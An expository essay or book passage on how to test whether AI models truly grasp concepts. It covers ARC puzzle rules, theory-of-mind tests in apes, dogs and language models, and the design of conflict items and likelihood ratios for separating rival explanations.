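The rule a model states may not be the one it used to produce its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule at least described the accompanying grid. On text puzzles, the rule matched the grid in 98 percent of o3's answers, 94 percent of Gemini's and 92 percent of Claude's.

This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to how the grids were produced. But a rule can match a grid without having produced it, because different rules can give the same grid, as the two rules in the invented puzzle do on grid A.

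The rules also varied between runs. When the team ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54 to 56 percent of them, though the overall share of rules in each category hardly changed. The figures therefore describe how often a model produces an unintended rule, but they don't show that it consistently solves a particular puzzle the same way.

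In another experiment, which didn't depend on explanations, the team replaced the digits that represent colours in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave the puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its scores in two runs fell from 77 and 81 percent to 63 and 67 percent. A solver that attended only to shapes and positions should have been unaffected. GPT-5.2 may have been using patterns in the numbers, or it may find digits easier to read after seeing so many ARC grids in that format. A tester could distinguish these possibilities by keeping the digits and shuffling which colour gets which number.

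### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

The demonstrations are all the evidence a solver has, so a model hasn't reasoned badly if it finds an unintended rule that fits them. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect, and they add that people sometimes want AI systems to find patterns humans would miss, for instance in protein sequences.

Still, unintended rules go with worse results on the test grids. The published percentages allow a comparison between answers with an intended rule and answers with an unintended one that fitted the demonstrations:

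| | Grids correct with an intended rule | Grids correct with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 96% | about 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 95% | about 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 77% | about 36% |

Hard puzzles could explain part of the difference, since they may lead a model both to miss the intended rule and to get the grid wrong. The answer key also follows the designers' rule, so if two rules fit the demonstrations, getting the answer marked correct depends partly on guessing which one the designers preferred. People are good at guessing this because they tend to notice the same things as the designers. Whether a model finds the intended rule matters a great deal to anyone who shows it a few examples and expects it to carry on as a person would, even though that rule isn't inherently more correct.

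### When the pictures get in the way

The team also gave the models the puzzles as images. The next table counts intended rules across all 480 test grids, whether or not the grid was correct.

| | Text: correct grids | Text: intended rules | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
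| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With text, o3 and Gemini got the grid right more often than they found the intended rule. With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they got the grid right. A reader who looked only at the scores would overrate the first two models' grasp of the intended ideas on text and underrate all three models' grasp on images. (Claude's two figures for text are about equal, so the warning about overrating applies less to Claude.)

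Reading an image accurately is an auxiliary demand. The models often got the size of a grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or confused colours. The team found such visual errors in 49 percent of o3's classifiable answers and 77 percent of Gemini's. A model that states the intended rule and then draws one column too many fails the puzzle, but this is poor evidence that it lacks the concept.

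### Five uses of one rule

Someone who has worked out a rule can usually do more with it than transform one more grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, used this idea to carry the potemkin method over to ARC. After seeing a puzzle's demonstrations, a model has to do five things, each in a fresh conversation:

- write a program that applies the rule to any suitable grid;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule;
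- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a transformed grid to one that could have produced it.

Software marks all the answers. The team ran five models twice on 400 public puzzles from the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1.

| | Ordinary test | Average over the five uses | All five uses | All five, if passes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
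| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 83.4% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 79.3% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 80.7% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 61.8% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 73.0% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

The three highest-scoring models, all proprietary, scored 84 to 89 percent on the ordinary test. Each of the five models succeeded at every use on only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles.

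Much of this drop comes from requiring success on all five uses. A solver who succeeds at each use 90 percent of the time, independently, will succeed at all five only 59 percent of the time. On the average use, GPT-5.4 scored less than four points lower than on the ordinary test, and Kimi scored almost ten points higher.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell calculated what each model would have scored if passing one use of a rule made it no more likely to pass another (last column of the table). Every model scored higher than this, as expected when some puzzles are harder than others. GPT-5.4's lowest score on any single use was 73.6 percent, for writing programs. If all its other failures had been on puzzles where it also failed to write a correct program, it would have passed all five uses on 73.6 percent of puzzles. It did so on only 46.6 percent, so on many puzzles it passed some uses and failed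 others.

Mixed results like these could come from a patchy grasp of the rule or from ordinary unreliability. To find out which, the team took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had succeeded at all five uses and tested it again. Trying each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5 percent of trials, compared with 20.2 percent when trying a single use five times. When the team left out the task of making up a new pair, the gap nearly disappeared, with figures of 15.0 and 14.4 percent. Repeating one use would have exposed most of the failures in this experiment.

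People haven't taken the five-part test, so nobody knows how often a competent person would manage all five uses. The scores also depend on how much a model reasons before it answers. Claude managed all five uses on only 21.8 percent of puzzles without a thinking budget.

### A correct program and a wrong answer

Because the models wrote their rules as programs, Beger, Yi and Mitchell could check whether the models' other answers followed those rules. They kept the programs that worked on both a puzzle's demonstrations and its test grid, then compared each program with the same model's answers when it judged pairs, created pairs and worked backwards. Correct answers agreed with the program 99.1 percent of the time, and wrong answers 21.1 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that models frequently contradict a rule they have correctly written as a program.

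The contrast between 99.1 and 21.1 is less damning than it sounds. If the model accepts a pair of grids that breaks the rule, a program that handles the pair correctly will reject it, so the program and the answer must disagree. They can agree on a wrong answer only if the program has a fault that the puzzle's own grids didn't reveal. We therefore learn little about the model from their disagreement on most wrong answers.

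A more informative measure is how often models that had written a correct program gave a wrong answer. The published counts show about 1,830 wrong answers out of 20,600, or 9 percent. The rate was 7 percent when models judged pairs and 16 percent when they made them up. The gap between stating a rule and using it is real, but smaller than "21.1 percent agreement" suggests.

These errors don't have to come from misunderstanding either. Some may be examples of the knowing-doing gap, since the model had to apply the rule without running its program. Each use also began in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the demonstrations and may have settled on a different one, as the 2025 models often seem to have done.

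### Fifty new puzzles

The 400 ARC puzzles are public, and at least some of the models had trained on them, so the team made 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC. On these, the models scored 17 to 64 percent on the ordinary test but succeeded at all five uses on only 1 to 8 percent of puzzles.

Recall could explain some of the drop in scores from the public puzzles to the new ones, but the new puzzles also seem to be harder. Two or three colleagues usually tried each new puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them solved it. The team did not record solving rates, so there is no human score to show how much harder the new puzzles are.

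To pass the judging task, a model has to be right about all five pairs. In P-ARC, about 71 percent of the pairs break the rule, and a program that always answers "invalid" would pass 16.0 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 19.0 percent and MiniMax 14.0 percent, so neither score is good evidence that the model could tell valid pairs from invalid ones. On the public puzzles, the same program would pass 19.1 percent of the time, and the models scored much higher, from 42 to 84 percent.

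Models accepted invalid pairs most often when the pairs contained people's mistakes. For the public puzzles, the team took these mistakes from *H-ARC* (2024), a large study of human attempts at ARC, and the models accepted between 8 and 31 percent of them. For P-ARC, the team used colleagues' failed attempts and errors that the puzzles' creators had devised, and the models accepted 47 to 71 percent. Human mistakes on these puzzles are often near misses, in which the person has the right idea but slips in carrying it out, so a model has to have the rule almost exactly right to reject them.

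### Several rules for one puzzle

A model might also accept an "invalid" pair because it follows a different rule that fits the demonstrations just as well. Beger, Yi and Mitchell acknowledge that ARC puzzles often allow more than one rule. They say the judging task measures whether a model follows the benchmark's chosen rule, and doesn't prove that no other rule fits.

In one of the public puzzles, the grids are three squares wide, and each row contains one grey square whose position decides what colour the row becomes. An earlier set of test software had extended the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Both versions fit every demonstration, but the team chose the narrow one because a solver has little reason to think of the other. When they marked the models' programs for all the puzzles against the broader software, only about 3 percent passed, compared with 57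 to 79 percent of the same programs under the narrow standard, because the two standards differ in which new cases the rules should cover.

More test grids can reveal whether a model's rule keeps working, and more demonstrations can rule out some alternative rules before the model answers. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tried both in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generating 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tested, solved at least one test grid on 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten on only 23 percent. Some of those failures were probably slips, since one wrong square makes the whole grid count as wrong.

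They also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles' demonstrations. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids on 2 percent of the puzzles. With 24, it solved all ten on 58 percent, more than any of the large models did with three. Extra demonstrations also help a network in other ways, but this improvement would be expected if three were too few to rule out unintended rules.

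## Testing whether a model has the concept of belief

A person who has the concept of belief knows that people act on what they take to be true, even when they are wrong. Psychologists have been trying to find out who else has this concept since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff published "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" Researchers who test language models now use the psychologists' experiments and face the same objections to them.

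### Seeing, or facing with nothing in the way

In a typical experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee can see two pieces of food, but a barrier hides one of them from a dominant rival. The low-ranking chimpanzee tends to go for the hidden piece. It may have worked out what its rival can see, or it may follow a rule based only on observable facts, such as "a dominant chimpanzee takes food that it has been facing with no barrier in between".

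The psychologist Daniel Povinelli argued that the standard experiments can't separate these two accounts. An animal can't directly perceive that another sees something, so it has to infer this from cues such as the direction of the other's face and eyes. It could respond to those cues alone and behave just as it would if it had inferred that the other sees the food. An experiment with a new cue doesn't help, since the rule can include that cue too.

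The objection also applies to tests of belief. In one experiment, apes watched videos of a man who saw an object put into one of two boxes and was away when somebody moved it. The apes looked towards the box where he would wrongly expect to find it. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, who ran this experiment, later accepted in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019) that the apes might only have followed a rule that people search for things where they last saw them.

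### The goggles test

In 1998, Cecilia Heyes proposed a test that an animal could not pass by relying on learned rules about behaviour. The animal tries on two pairs of goggles of different colours, only one of which it can see through. It then meets somebody wearing one of the pairs. It has never watched anyone behave in these goggles, so it has no rule about how people in them act. If it treats wearers of the two pairs differently, it must be drawing on its own experience of seeing or not seeing.

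Human infants pass a version of this test at 18 months. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some infants wore a trick blindfold that they could see through and others wore an ordinary one. The first group was more likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult. Chimpanzees gave mixed results. They didn't prefer to beg from a person in a see-through mask over one in an opaque mask, but when they competed with a person for food, they tried to steal from behind the screen that blocked the person's view.

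Kano and colleagues combined the goggles test with a test of false belief. They showed 47 apes a cloth barrier, which was see-through from close up for half of them and opaque for the rest. From a distance the two barriers looked the same. Every ape then watched the same video, in which an actor sees an object go into one of two boxes and hides behind the barrier. Another character moves the object to the second box and then takes it away. The actor comes back and reaches towards a point between the boxes. An ape that knows the barrier is opaque should expect him to try the box where the object was first placed, while one that has seen through the barrier should have no such expectation, because the actor will have watched the object being taken away.

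The apes' first looks did not differ between the groups, but their total looking times did. The opaque group looked longer at the first box, while the other group showed no preference. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the comparison of looking times included 30 apes and had a p-value of 0.033, and there was no difference in first looks.

Lonardo and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind with 92 pet dogs, and the dogs failed in both. Dogs do well on tests with visible cues, such as whether a person's eyes are open, so the goggles test can distinguish animals that would get similar results on ordinary tests. To check that the dogs had learned which of two tunnels had a clear screen inside, an experimenter chopped food out of sight. In the first experiment, 23 of the 32 dogs went to the clear tunnel first. Forgetting therefore probably doesn't explain why the dogs failed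 to use this knowledge when judging what the experimenter could see.

Some researchers still reject this solution. Heyes herself suggested more mundane explanations for the results with infants, such as the trick blindfold distracting them less, so that they followed the events better. Kano and colleagues measured where their apes looked during the video and found no such difference. A philosophical objection from Robert Lurz and others is harder to answer. They have argued that an animal could learn from its own experience that a barrier leaves a clear line between a face and an object, and expect others to act accordingly, without any idea that those others *see* the object. Lonardo and colleagues reply that a barrier is opaque or transparent only for a creature with eyes, so the animal must at least have learned something about vision. Kyoto University's *Apes are shown to rely on self-experience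 to anticipate others' actions* (2019) quotes Kano as planning to test further alternatives to mind-reading.

The goggles test doesn't answer Povinelli completely, but his rival account now needs more than a rule about faces and eyes. The animal has to learn a hidden property of a barrier from its own experience and apply it to someone else's position, which is much of what people do when they judge what another person can see.

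### The false-belief task

Psychologists usually test children for the concept of belief with stories in which somebody is wrong. If a character's belief is true, a child can answer a question about it just by saying how things are. The *false-belief task* removes that option, and children typically begin to pass it at around four. It has two common versions:

- In *unexpected contents*, a container has a misleading label or appearance. A bag of popcorn says "chocolate", and the child has to say what somebody who has not looked inside will think is in it.
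- In *unexpected transfer*, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves it to a box. The child has to say where John will look.

Michal Kosinski gave such stories to language models. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, to avoid stories that the models might have memorised. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski argued that either the tests are valid and models now have theory of mind, or models don't have it and psychologists need to rethink tests they have relied on for decades.

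In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman rewrote the stories so that the character should no longer be wrong, or at least have no reason to trust the label. He tested GPT-3.5, an older model that had passed the originals.

| Change to the story | Wrong completion | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is clear plastic | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
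| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | John thinks it is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | John thinks it is where he left it | 97% |
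| Mark phones to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is where John left it | 99% |

The last change gives the strongest evidence that GPT-3.5 lacks the concept of belief. To answer correctly, it only has to recognise that the person who moved the cat knows where he put it, and it needs no knowledge of plastic or of cats on baskets. A solver that had learned to name the place where the object isn't would make the same mistake and still pass the standard task. GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details unrelated to the story. When Ullman used "She loves eating" as the prompt for the clear bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, but adding a space before one sentence made it favour chocolate.

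Ullman rejects both sides of Kosinski's dilemma. He argues that a test can be valid for children and still provide little evidence about a machine, as with a robot built to pass the mirror test. He also argues that a few failures can outweigh many passes. If a machine solves a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but completely fails at 213 × 261, we should not report 99 percent success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that the machine memorised the other answers.

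GPT-4 did no better on the transparent container test. Natalie Shapira and colleagues built a larger set of test items from Ullman's idea, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered only 18.8 percent of them correctly.

### What newer models do

On the unaltered task, recent models can be more accurate than people. Adults who know where an object really is often find it hard to judge where somebody else will look for it, because their own knowledge distorts the estimate. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), human adults showed this bias and GPT-5 did not. GPT-5 gave almost 100 percent to the container that the character had reason to choose. Under a strict behaviour-matching standard, this would lower the model's score, because people don't answer that way.

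Results on the altered stories are more mixed. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new stories written on Ullman's principles, because the originals had been public for years. Hu and colleagues warn that companies can train a model on newly published test items, which makes it look more sophisticated without changing how it works. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude that reasons before answering all got full marks on a story about a see-through shoe box with a misleading label, while Grok 3 mini lost a few marks.

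All four did badly on two transfer stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a clear bag of water and Lin later moves it to an aquarium. In the other, the flower is moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. GPT-5 got half marks for the aquarium story, and every other score was zero. Claude's summary of its reasoning about the suitcase story described it as "a classic false belief task" and gave the chest as the place Adu would look, without mentioning that he might see the flower when he walked in.

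That looks like a familiar template applied to a story it doesn't fit. But the stories are poor evidence by themselves. There is only one for each kind of change, and de Haan and colleagues didn't give them to people. In Ullman's version of the second story, John looks around the room. The new version leaves this out, and Adu only enters, not knowing what happened while he was away. A careful reader could reasonably answer that he will look on the chest first, because he left the flower there.

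Better evidence for the template comes from scores that de Haan and colleagues take from a 2025 study of a larger benchmark, which asks about both false and true beliefs. When OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned briefly, it got 62.5 percent of the false-belief questions and 65.5 percent of the true-belief questions right. With long reasoning, it got 99.5 and 28.5 percent. A solver that always assumes people have missed the latest change would also do nearly perfectly on the famous false-belief questions and poorly on the easy true-belief ones. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, improved on true beliefs when it reasoned for longer, though it still got only 49 percent. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to include true beliefs in any test of false ones.

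### Saying what someone believes and using it

People attribute beliefs largely to predict what others will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether models can get from attributing a belief to predicting behaviour. Suppose a story says that the milk in a sealed carton has gone sour and that a shopper takes the carton to the till. A tester can ask whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether what she did was reasonable.

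On a benchmark with questions of these three kinds, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly identified the mental state 99.4 percent of the time but correctly predicted the behaviour only 28.9 percent of the time. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The model's errors were therefore systematic, as if it had worked out what the shopper knew but then predicted her behaviour from what the reader knows.

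Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the figure to 63.2 percent. Saxena and colleagues take this to show that the ordinary test had understated what the model could achieve, but not that the model already had everything it needed. The remaining errors don't prove that it lacks the ability either, since other kinds of help might work. Showing Llama a solved example raised its score for predicting behaviour to 66 percent but lowered its score for judging what was reasonable from 26.2 to 14 percent.

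The three models in that study are small by current standards, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and the gap may be narrower in large models. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*) asked six models to produce particular beliefs in others. For example, a model could make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen by bringing him into the kitchen while the machine is there, sending him out and then moving the machine. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants.

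Each task also had a version with ordinary questions about a story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in 355 of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, but achieved the goal by acting in only 209. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, with 338 and 350, but its failures were mostly on different tasks. It achieved the goal by acting in 74 of the 102 tasks where it got a question wrong. One possible reason is that a program generated the events in the story, whereas a model that acts can choose a sequence of events it finds easy to follow. A tester who wants to know whether a model can manage people's beliefs would have learned little from its answers to questions about them.

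Slater and colleagues say that shortcuts could still explain the results. They also found that the models' success varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a hotel, than people's did, and suggest that the models may lack a single general ability. That inference is weak for GPT-5, because with 88 false-belief tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce differences of about the size they report.

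Researchers can also test how a model uses beliefs by writing rival strategies as formulas and seeing which best fits its choices. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with two games. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The first formula describes an employee who learns only which choices have been rewarded. In the second, the employee predicts the employer from past behaviour, and in the third, the employee also considers how their own choices will affect the employer. The third formula fitted people best. In the other game, a form of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit its opponent and outperformed people.

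The method has the advantage of not relying on a high score alone. Three other models earned much more in the inspection game when the prompt made them predict the employer's choice first. But only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, so the higher earnings don't show that all three had begun to work out what the employer was thinking. DeepSeek's model predicted at chance and Gemini's below it. Across all the groups, players who changed their choice more often earned more, so the prompt may have helped these two partly by making them vary their choices more.

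### What a failure shows

Kosinski's critics treat models' failures on altered stories as evidence that the models lack the concept of belief. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the general habit of interpreting failures this way while overlooking a task's auxiliary demands, such as reading the picture in a grid puzzle.

Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with a grammar experiment by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. A tester can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and have it answer with a number. She can also skip the question and check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test. Millière and Rathkopf consider answering questions about grammar a *genuine* demand because it lowers the score, and an *auxiliary* one because a speaker can be sensitive to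 grammar without being able to discuss it.

How much reasoning a tester allows can matter in the same way. Claude got full marks on the see-through shoe box when it could reason first and half marks when it couldn't. Anyone who tested it only without reasoning would have underrated the model.

Comparisons with people are especially easy to get wrong. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), asks for "species-fair" comparisons, in which neither side faces an obstacle that the other doesn't. Researchers can give machines some of the limits that people have, give people some of the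 limits of machines, or give each side a different task suited to it. The chimpanzee results support the last option, because the animals failed when they begged but passed when they stole.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, which affects how people interpret a model's successes. It is the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't solve the problem as people do. But a network that adds by an unfamiliar method can still add, provided the method works for new numbers. Millière and Rathkopf therefore reject the requirement that a model compute as people do, and look instead at how general its method is. By that measure, GPT-3.5 did badly on Ullman's stories because whatever method it used didn't carry over from John to Mark, not because it was unlike a human.

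### The transparent bag, taken apart

The transparent bag seems an ideal example for Millière and Rathkopf's argument. A model trained on text has never looked through plastic, so it may understand belief but not realise that Sam can see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* explains the failures this way and cites an experiment that tested each part of the story separately.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) supports a different explanation. The researchers gave GPT-4 fourteen stories about transparent containers with the wrong label. In one, Anna is delighted to find a container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model must say which of the two she loves eating. The researchers then added one missing step at a time and ran each story twenty times.

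| What the story says | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

If GPT-4's trouble had been with transparency, the second and third versions should have helped, but they made no difference. GPT-4 did much better when the story said that Anna recognised the contents. The version in which she recognises the label is a good control because it is just as long and differs from the last version only in what she recognises, so the extra words alone don't explain the gain.

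GPT-4, then, was missing the step from looking at something to knowing what it is. Pi and colleagues call this step arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. It is also part of the concept of *belief*. Someone who could say what follows from Anna's belief, but didn't know that looking at ice cream gives people beliefs about it, would have a poor grasp of what a belief is. A defender of GPT-4 could disagree and point to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025), which uses a list of seven abilities that make up theory of mind and separates understanding how perception leads to knowledge from understanding false beliefs. But that separation is useful mainly for sorting tests. It is fairest to say that GPT-4 had part of the concept.

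The 90 percent should also be interpreted carefully. Once a story states that Anna recognises what is inside, the model doesn't have to infer what she knows. It only has to infer what she likes from what she knows and the fact that she is delighted. Pi and colleagues reasonably take this inference as evidence against pure pattern-matching, but the original story was meant to test a different one.

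People may find these stories hard too. Pi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by James Strachan and others in which people also did rather poorly with the transparent container. A reader may assume that a storyteller mentions a label because it matters. If many people choose jam and a model does too, that choice doesn't show that the model lacks a concept they have. But a score of 20 percent, where guessing would give 50, still needs explaining.

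### Excuses that can fail

A sceptic can fairly object that this kind of defence never has to end, because every task requires something besides the concept. If the model fails with a clear bag, a defender can say it doesn't know about plastic. If it still fails after someone explains the plastic, the defender can say it doesn't know about looking.

Millière and Buckner (2024) take the complaint seriously in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*. They note that linguists have long excused people's grammatical mistakes as lapses of memory or attention, often without independent evidence. Without such evidence, an excuse merely protects a theory from results that count against it. But it would be unfair to reject these excuses only for machines, so it is better to ask for evidence for both people and machines.

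We can test whether some other demand of the task caused a model's failure by removing that demand while still testing the concept. If the demand was the cause, the score should rise, and by more than it does after an equally large change that keeps the demand. This test counts against blaming GPT-4's failure on transparency, since explaining the word did not raise its score. The change must also not supply what the question tests. The reminder that improved Llama's predictions is hard to interpret because it specified which belief to use, and selecting that belief was part of what the question tested.

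A tester can also check whether the subject can meet the demand in a task that doesn't involve the concept. Lonardo and colleagues did this when they checked that their dogs remembered which tunnel was clear. If the dogs had failed the check, their failure on the main test would have shown nothing about whether they understand seeing.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail the flower stories because a reader has to picture the room to realise that Adu will see the flower, which models can't do easily. They also cite a story in which flour has exploded all over a kitchen, where two models answered that the father might not have noticed. The explanation is plausible, but so far the only evidence for it is that the failures are similar. A tester could ask the same models what is visible from the door of the room, without mentioning Adu or what he thinks. If they leave out the flower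 on the suitcase, that would support the explanation. If they describe it correctly but still answer that Adu will go to the chest, even when the story says that he has looked around, the problem is in how they infer what he believes from what he sees.

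## How to design a test that separates rival accounts

Asking a model what is visible from the door of Adu's room is useful because two explanations of its earlier mistake predict different answers. Testers don't have to wait for a lucky idea to find such questions. They can follow a procedure:

1. Name the rival accounts of the model's answers.
2. Write each account as a program, or as a rule that a person could follow without using any judgement.
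3. Run every rule on the candidate questions.
4. Keep the questions on which the rules give different answers.

The procedure also identifies tests that can't show that a model has the concept, because a program without it would pass too. A program that always names the container that doesn't hold the object passes every standard story about the moved cat, and one that always says "prime" passes the test with 500 primes. Adding a thousand more questions of either kind wouldn't help, because the same programs would pass those too.

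*SEA-NLI* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a benchmark about Southeast Asian culture. The model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The rival rule only counts the words the two sentences share. It scored about 57 percent on the unfiltered questions and about 40 percent on a hard set that remained after filtering, where guessing would score roughly 33 percent. Filtering hardly lowered the rule's score on the normal set, where it still got 54 percent.

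### What one answer is worth

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an answer supports one account over another. It is the probability of the answer if the first account is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose that a model misapplies its rule on 2 percent of questions, whichever rule it follows. Each correct answer to the original ten numbers then has a probability of 0.98 under both "prime" and "odd", so the ratio for all ten is 0.98¹⁰/0.98¹⁰, or 1. Someone who thought "odd" ten times likelier before the test, because it is the simpler rule, should still think it ten times likelier after a perfect score.

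A "no" to 9 has a probability of 0.98 if the model has learned "prime" and only 0.02 if it has learned "odd", so it favours "prime" by a factor of 49. Odds of ten to one against "prime" become about five to one in its favour. A "no" to 15 multiplies the odds by 49 again, provided the model's slips are independent. Asking about 9 a second time gives less evidence, since the model might have memorised that 9 isn't prime. It also helps to ask about 2, which is prime but not odd, because a model inclined to answer "no" would get 9 and 15 right anyway.

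Recall is harder to test because the account is incomplete until the tester specifies what the model does with a number it doesn't remember. Writing the account as a program shows what is missing. With the stored list in the opening example, the answer was "no" for every number not on the list, so it would be right for 9,991 (97 × 103) by luck. A more realistic version remembers the verdicts on familiar numbers and calls an unfamiliar number prime if it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so it gets 9,991 wrong.

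A model that understands primes might also wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether 9,991 is prime. To find a divisor by trying primes in order, it has to get as far as 97, the twenty-fifth prime, and divide correctly. Suppose it fails 40 percent of the time, and a model relying on recall correctly answers "no" 2 percent of the time. A "no" then favours understanding over recall by 0.6/0.02, or 30, while a "yes" favours recall by only 0.98/0.4, or about 2.5. A pass on this question is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure.

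| Question | Right answer | "Odd" gives | Recall, then last digit, gives | A right answer favours "prime" over "odd" by | A right answer favours "prime" over recall by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the original ten | yes or no | the right answer | the right answer | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | no | yes | no | 49 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | 49 | 1 |
| 9,991 | no | yes | yes | 30 | 30 |

After a failure, the tester can tell the model that 97 × 103 = 9,991 and ask again. If the model still answers "prime", arithmetic doesn't explain the failure. If it changes its answer, it can use the fact that a number with such divisors isn't prime, but this doesn't show that it would have looked for them. The tester can also ask for the remainder from each division. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* counts written remainders as clear evidence that a model is carrying out the check, and treats a bare assertion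 that each prime fails to divide the number as ambiguous.

The slip rates here are invented, and a real tester would have to estimate them from similar questions. The ratio is 1 whatever the slip rate, as long as the rate is the same under both accounts.

### Conflict items

A *conflict item* is a question on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "Is 9 prime?" is a conflict item for the shortcut of calling every odd number prime. Testers often build conflict items as *minimal pairs*, two questions that differ in one small way that changes the right answer. For instance, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", even though the last two sentences contain the same words.

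McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used this idea on the language models of the time. They wrote out three shortcuts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another:

- It follows if all its words appear in the first sentence.
- It follows if it is an unbroken run of words from the first sentence. (This wrongly gets "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".)
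- It follows if it is a complete grammatical unit of the first sentence. (This wrongly gets "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".)

There was reason to suspect that models used these rules, because 2,158 examples in the usual training data agreed with the word-overlap rule and only 261 went against it. The rules give the right answer on half of the 30,000 sentence pairs in the HANS test and the wrong answer on the other half. Four models that had done well on the ordinary test were almost perfect on the first half. On the second half, they mostly scored below 10 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent.

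A score near zero is more informative than a score of 50 percent would have been, because a model could get 50 percent by guessing. To get nearly everything wrong, a model has to be following something like the shortcut. People also made mistakes (online workers averaged 76 percent), but about equally often on both halves of the test, so the shortcuts don't explain their errors.

Ordinary questions can fail almost entirely to separate rival accounts. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), 100 copies of BERT differed only in the order of their training examples and the random starting values of one small part. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the ordinary test. They then had to recognise, for example, that "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The worst copy got none of these questions right,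 and the best got 66 percent.

Conflict items remove the shortcut the tester identified, but a model can learn another. When McCoy and colleagues added similar sentence pairs to the training data, the models did very well on HANS. Then the team withheld some sentence types from the added data, and BERT scored 0 percent on pairs where the second sentence did follow from a passive first sentence. It had probably learned from the remaining examples that nothing follows from a passive sentence. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) blocks the original shortcut more directly by giving both kinds of pair the same amount of word overlap, so that counting shared words can't help.

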